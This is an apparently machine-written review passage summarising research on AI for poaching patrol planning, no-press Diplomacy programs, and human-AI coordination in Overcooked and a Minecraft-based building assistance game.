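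*Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Kar, Ford and colleagues, 2017) then moved away from behavioural game theory. Its system, INTERCEPT, combines many decision trees, each of which sorts areas using a series of simple questions. The trees predicted attacks better than quantal-response models in a comparison of 41 models on two years of data from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. In a one-month field test, rangers who followed the predictions found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares, including a roll of elephant snares that nobody had set yet.

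The difference in tasks may explain why this seems to contradict the laboratory results. Players in the laboratory could see the rewards and the probability of a guard, so a model based on those numbers had the right inputs. Nobody knows exactly what a poacher believes about patrols or what he expects to earn. The decision trees could use any features of the land that predicted snares, so nobody had to specify the poacher's payoffs.

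High accuracy on such records can mean very little. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) reports data with as few as one positive record for every 200 negative ones. On that data, a program that always predicted "no poaching" would be right 99.5% of the time but would never identify any poaching. Field tests are more informative, particularly when rangers also search areas classified as low-risk. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes an eight-month field test in 27 areas that the model had classified as either high or low threat. In a later test at Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, rangers found no poaching in the low-risk areas despite comparable effort there.

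A count of snares without such a comparison is harder to interpret. *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018) reports that rangers in China found 22 snares in two days on routes suggested by a model, but only 7 in 34 patrols over the following months. The rangers attributed the drop to stricter enforcement against poaching that year. They may be right, but the model's early success could also have been luck.

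Rangers need more than an accurate forecast to decide where to patrol, because poachers react to patrols. In real poaching records, heavier patrols in one area led to less poaching there in the next period, but the poachers moved to neighbouring areas. The designers of PAWS therefore kept a game-theoretic planner after they switched to machine learning for the forecasts. *AI for Social Impact* reports that including the game while training the predictor improves the defender's payoff. Training only for accuracy gives all errors equal weight, even though an error about an area rangers would never visit does no harm and an error about one they are deciding whether to guard can lead to more animals being killed.

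By 2020, rangers had tested PAWS in Uganda, Cambodia, Malaysia and China, and its developers planned to make it available at more than 800 sites (*Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, 2020).

### Seven players and no guarantee

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe before the First World War. Everyone writes their orders in secret and reveals them at the same time, and the game uses no dice. An army attacking alone cannot dislodge another army, so players have to support each other's attacks, and they often betray one another later. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they can only signal their intentions through their moves.

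Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained a neural network called DipNet to imitate human players, using more than 150,000 of their games. They then trained a second version further through self-play, in which a program improves by playing copies of itself. Both versions beat the popular rule-based programs of the time, but those matches did not test them against people.

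A later program searched for an equilibrium at each turn, considering only moves suggested by a network trained to imitate human players. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) reports that the program ranked in the top 2% of players on a popular Diplomacy website, where its opponents didn't know it was a program. Solving for an equilibrium worked well here, but the program relied on records of human games to narrow down the moves first.

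*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) trained a program, DORA, entirely through self-play, without human data. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA became better than the best humans, as the zero-sum guarantee would suggest. In the seven-player game, it learned a style of play incompatible with that of programs trained on human games. The paper takes this as strong evidence that Diplomacy has several equilibria, and concludes that self-play alone may not be enough to reach superhuman play.

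In a simplified example, two players can each attack rival A or rival B, and an attack succeeds only if both choose the same one. Either joint attack is an equilibrium. A program trained through self-play might settle on B and succeed every time it plays with a copy of itself. But if people attack A 90% of the time, the program will succeed with a human partner only 10% of the time, and more self-play would reinforce its choice of B.

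piKL, which penalises a policy for departing from what people usually do, can fix this. Suppose both players in the example use it, with human play as the anchor and a successful attack worth 1. At λ = 0.5, the only equilibrium has each of them attacking A about 98% of the time. But at λ = 0.1 the penalty is so weak that attacking B together becomes an equilibrium again. The program has to stay close enough to human play to keep human conventions, while still being free to avoid human mistakes. Jacob and colleagues found that this was possible in Diplomacy itself, where piKL predicted people's moves as well as pure imitation did and played much better.

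*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* adds the penalty to self-play. As the program trains, it builds a model of human play and learns to respond well to that model. Two versions, both called Diplodocus, entered a 200-game tournament with 62 people, who ranged from beginners to experts. Both had a higher average score than every other participant who played more than two games. They ranked first and third by Elo rating, which accounts for opponents' strength.

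## Working with people: cooking and building games

A person who shares a goal with a machine has no reason to mislead it, but can still be hard to predict because there are often several equally good ways to divide the work. A program that has practised only with copies of itself learns one of these ways, as DORA did in Diplomacy, and may fail with a person who uses another. Researchers have tested remedies mainly in two video games, one about cooking and one about building.

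### Several equally good ways to cooperate

Suppose two cooks share a ring-shaped corridor that is too narrow to pass each other in. They earn 1 if both walk the same way round, and 0 if they meet head-on. A self-play program that always walks clockwise averages only 0.5 with people if half of them prefer anticlockwise.

The program could instead wait to see which way its partner goes and then follow, losing 0.1 for the delay. It would then earn 0.9 with anyone who sets off without waiting. But waiting never helps in self-play once the copies all walk clockwise, so the program doesn't learn to do it. Waiting becomes worthwhile only if more than 10% of its training partners walk the other way.

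Mistakes also matter more when goals are shared, because the zero-sum guarantee no longer applies. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) contrasts two small games. In the competitive game, a program makes the move that guarantees it a payoff of at least 3, and it gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it makes the move that earns 8 if the person makes the move it expects, and it gets 1, the worst possible result, when she doesn't.

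Programs that train together can also develop conventions that nobody else would understand. In the card game Hanabi, where players give each other hints, one set of programs learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play.

### Training with a copy of a person

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. They repeat this as many times as they can. Each of the five kitchens poses a different coordination problem. Cramped Room makes collisions likely. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for different jobs. Coordination Ring is like the corridor described above. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the cooks do best by passing onions across a counter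 instead of carrying them around it.

The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They trained a clone on half of the recordings, then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train a program to score as highly as possible with that clone. They trained a second clone on the other half to stand in for a new person in tests. For comparison, they trained one program by self-play and another in a population of three programs that played together.

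The self-play and population programs did very well with their usual partners but much worse with the stand-in. The clone-trained program did much better with the stand-in, though not as well as a program trained with the stand-in itself. A separate test showed that a planner can do badly when its model of its partner is slightly wrong. The planner searched for the best response to the first clone, but when its partner was the second clone, the two often got stuck repeating the same moves.

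Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, who each played in all five kitchens with one of the three programs. The clone-trained program scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Its overall lead was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. In some kitchens, a person playing with this program scored significantly more than two people playing together.

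Carroll and colleagues left out from these results 41 games in which people made little effort to cooperate, and mostly watched the program or got in its way. With those games included, the clone-trained program still did significantly better than the population program, but its lead over the self-play program fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

The advantage may have been weaker with people because people adapt. In Coordination Ring, the self-play program kept colliding with people until they gave way. In Cramped Room, it always delivered soup by the same route, even if someone was standing in it, and people learned to keep clear. The clones couldn't adapt in this way, so simulations underestimated how well such programs did with people. The clones were also poor models of people in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. The researchers had also improved the programs' training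 settings for the published simulations but did not repeat the study with people.

The clone-trained program may instead have succeeded because a clone is more erratic than a self-play program, so practising with one exposes a program to more situations, whether or not the clone resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but accepted that enough variety in training might recover most of the lost performance. If so, designers might not need human data.

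### Practising with many artificial partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested this idea at DeepMind with a method called fictitious co-play. They trained 32 programs by self-play from different random starting points, so that the programs could settle on different conventions. They saved each program before training, at half its final score, and at the end, which gave them 96 partners ranging from incompetent to expert. They then trained a new program to score as highly as possible across all of these partners. The partners no longer learned, so the new program had to adapt to them.

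The less skilled partners were essential. The table gives the average number of soups per game when the new program played with partners that were not part of its training.

| Partner in the test | Trained with partners at all three stages | Trained with expert partners only |
|---|---|---|
| **Clone of people** | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| **Self-play programs of varied skill** | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| **Untrained programs** | 8.6 | 1.0 |

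Real players stood still most of the time, which expert programs seldom do, so a program that has practised only with expert programs has little experience of such partners.

Strouse and colleagues had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with different programs. The program trained by fictitious co-play delivered significantly more soup with people than the programs trained by self-play, in a population of programs, or with a clone. People also preferred it to the other three. The clone-trained program beat the self-play program, which supports Carroll and colleagues' finding, but it did not deliver significantly more soup than the population-trained program.

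This comparison was a weak test of human data. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games between people in each kitchen, less than a third as many as Carroll and colleagues, and used half of that data to train the clone. The study therefore shows that 96 varied artificial partners can be better than one clone trained on very little data. A larger or more varied set of human models might have done better.

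All 96 partners had also trained to maximise the game's score, but people may have other preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a kitchen where cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are farther away. Under fictitious co-play, every partner learned to cook only onions there. The program trained with these partners then ignored a person who was fetching tomatoes and put onions in her pot, which made the soup worthless.

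Yu and colleagues' solution is to give each training partner a hidden utility,

R_w = w · φ,

where φ records events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and w holds randomly chosen weights. A partner with a high weight on tomatoes will fetch tomatoes even if onions would score more. The partner learns to maximise R_w while a second program learns to maximise the game's score, until the two are close to a Nash equilibrium. The researchers repeat this with many sets of weights, discard partners that behave alike, and combine the rest with partners that pursue the ordinary score. A final program then trains with the whole group.

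They prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden utility makes it part of an equilibrium. Armstrong and Mindermann's similar result, that any wish can explain any behaviour, was an obstacle to inferring what people want. Here the flexibility is useful, because the designer only needs to cover how people might act, not why. In practice, the list of events the designer has to choose limits the variety of behaviour.

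With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, Yu and colleagues' program scored 278, while three programs trained without hidden utilities scored between 16 and 23. The gains with people were smaller. In a study with 60 volunteers across five kitchens, all four programs scored about the same in the two simplest kitchens. In a kitchen with three pots and several recipes, Yu and colleagues' program scored 383 on average, compared with 317 to 324 for the others. It also did significantly better in the Counter Circuit kitchen. Modelling unusual preferences may help most where people have a real choice about how to play.

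Any fixed group of partners can represent only so many styles. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, instead train a model that can generate new partners. An encoder turns the record of a game into a short list of numbers, z, that summarises the player's style. A decoder predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far. Training looks for the encoder q and decoder p that maximise

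Σ_t log p(a_t | z, the game so far) − β × KL(q(z | the whole game) ‖ a standard normal distribution).

The first term is behaviour cloning with the player's style as an extra input. The second term keeps the styles close to a common centre, so a randomly drawn z is likely to produce a plausible player, including one whose style lies between those in the records. The machine draws a new z for each training game, so it trains with a new partner each time.

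This model can learn from games between people or between artificial partners, so Liang and colleagues could compare the two sources. Contrary to earlier published results, training on human data was highly effective in tests with people, especially in a new and more complex kitchen. Their method improved on earlier ones with either source. They can also use a few human games to find the range of z that people occupy, then draw most training partners from that range.

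Researchers usually train and test programs of this kind in the same kitchen. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the kitchen and the partner in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained partners by self-play in computer-generated kitchens and, as in fictitious co-play, saved each one at three stages of training. The final program trained with 18 of these partners in many kitchens. It also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which depends partly on its partner's next action.

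In the study, 73 people each played one game with each of six programs, in either the Coordination Ring or the Counter Circuit kitchen. The new program had not trained in the test kitchen, but it scored significantly higher than the other five, four of which had trained there. People also rated it as better at adapting and less frustrating.

A wider range of partners doesn't seem to explain this success. On a measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, the new program's partners scored 0.30, those of fictitious co-play 0.31, and the most varied group 0.43. Varied kitchens were not enough by themselves either. In a simpler game, where two players must meet at the same goal, a program that had practised in many settings but only with itself earned about half as much as the new program when both the setting and the partner were unfamiliar.

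The prediction task also helped, since scores with other programs fell when Zhang and colleagues removed it. The trained program adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it added an onion to the nearest pot if its partner was an expert. With a less skilled partner, it tended to walk to a pot that needed one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking. None of the six programs had trained on human data, so the study doesn't show whether such data would have helped further.

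### Helping someone build a house

Every program in Overcooked is given the scoring rules. The building game in *AssistanceZero* is an assistance game because only the person knows the goal. She sees a blueprint of a house in a world based on Minecraft, while the assistant sees only her actions. Either of them can place or break blocks. They gain 1 point for each correct change and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

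A standard reinforcement learning program learned to do almost nothing in the building game. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong. If only 20% of the blocks it places are correct, it loses an average of 0.6 points per block, so it does better by standing still. Even after adjustments to its training, it built only about 7% of the house.

The algorithm that the paper proposes separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The assistant then searches through possible sequences of actions, using the expected reward

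Σ_θ p(θ | what has happened so far) × R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where each θ is a possible house. If the assistant is 90% sure that a block belongs in a gap, placing it is worth about 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With a simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks she had to place or break from 200 to 158.

An assistant that learns this way needs a simulated person to practise with. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions by five people. In half the sessions the person worked alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. They used these records to compare eight models of a person.

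Two of the models assume near-optimal play. One was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, with a bonus for randomness that makes it roughly Boltzmann-rational. The other was trained with AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with search. Three are clones, one trained on the solo sessions, one on the assisted sessions and one on both. The last three each use piKL to combine one of the clones with a search for higher reward.

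The table gives each model's cross-entropy in predicting people building alone (lower is better) and the share of the house it completed in a given time.

| Model | Cross-entropy | After 3 minutes | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PPO** | 12.23 | 79% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| **AlphaZero** | 6.85 | 82% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| **Clone, solo sessions** | 2.11 | 8% | 13% | 30% | 58% |
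| **Clone, assisted sessions** | 2.13 | 10% | 18% | 40% | 71% |
| **Clone, all sessions** | 1.89 | 9% | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| **piKL, solo sessions** | 2.18 | 25% | 40% | 66% | 82% |
| **piKL, assisted sessions** | 2.25 | 26% | 42% | 74% | 92% |
| **piKL, all sessions** | 1.98 | 26% | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| **People** | | 25% | 42% | 80% | 95% |

Cross-entropy is the average negative log-likelihood, the same measure Binz and colleagues used for Centaur. A score of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of 15% for the action the person took, 6.85 to about 0.1%, and 12.23 to about one in 200,000.

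The near-optimal models built much faster than people, but that may not be the only reason they predicted people's actions so badly. People can place the blocks of a house in many equally good orders, and a program trained to build quickly may settle on one. It would then give a very low probability to starting with a different wall, even though that is not a mistake. If so, these scores partly reflect the problem of multiple conventions and exaggerate how far people are from optimal play.

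The clones predicted individual actions best but built more slowly than people, probably because their errors compounded. Combining the clone trained on all sessions with piKL made its predictions slightly worse, but the share of the house it had completed was within 5 percentage points of people's at all four times. Some of this match came from tuning, because the researchers chose how closely piKL followed the clone partly by comparing its pace with people's. In 5 minutes, it completed 60% of the house when it followed the clone more loosely and 36% when it followed the clone more closely, compared with 42% for people.

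The piKL models also planned as if the assistant would do nothing. Search helped them pursue the goal more effectively, but anything they captured about how people respond to help came from the clones.

The researchers trained one assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with near-optimal models did worst, and those trained with piKL generally did best. Because the test partners were models, these results are only indirect evidence about real people. Six of the eight partners were clones or used a clone, which may have favoured assistants trained with similar partners.

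The study with people used the assistant that had trained with the last piKL model in the table. After a practice round, 16 people each built the same house four times, in random order: alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human. On average, they rated the piKL-trained assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also placed or broke significantly fewer blocks with the piKL-trained assistant than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it could remove others like them.

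The imitation-trained assistant first learned, without seeing the blueprint, to predict a clone's actions in 10,000 simulated sessions. It then learned to copy an experienced player from only nine recorded sessions of that player helping people, so imitation might do better with more data. The other assistant was also built from a small set of recordings, but it used them to model the person it was helping. It could then practise with that model in as many simulated sessions as it needed, including in situations that nobody had recorded.

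### How far human data, variety and planning each help

The cooking studies seem to disagree about human data because they made different comparisons. Carroll and colleagues compared a clone with copies of a self-play program or a population of three, while Strouse and colleagues compared a clone with 96 varied partners. A single clone also covers only part of what people do. Yu and colleagues found that cloned models produced a much narrower range of games than real players. Liang and colleagues' results suggest that human data can be very useful when the model preserves the differences between people.

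Comparing scores from different studies is a poor way to decide which method is best. Yu and colleagues retrained fictitious co-play with their own settings and tested it in Asymmetric Advantages with Carroll and colleagues' cloned model of a person. It scored 283, compared with 141 for the best previously published result on that test and 300 for Yu and colleagues' own method. Better training therefore made a much larger difference than changing the method, at least with this simulated partner.

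The evidence for planning is more consistent. Carroll and colleagues also used the clone itself as the machine's policy. Paired with the stand-in, it did better than the self-play program but worse than the program trained to respond to the clone. The building game gave a similar result with real people, who found the imitation-trained assistant much less helpful. In both games, copying people worked better for predicting the partner than for choosing the machine's own actions.

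These methods still leave out much of how a person and a machine adapt to each other. The simulated partners can react to what the program does during a game, but they don't learn its habits from one game to the next. Real players do, which should usually help because they share the machine's goal. The studies were too short to show how much it would help, since Strouse and colleagues' games lasted one minute and Zhang and colleagues' participants met each program only once. Most of this research also relies on one game, Overcooked. Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use it to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners, and nearly all of them vary the partner but not the kitchen.
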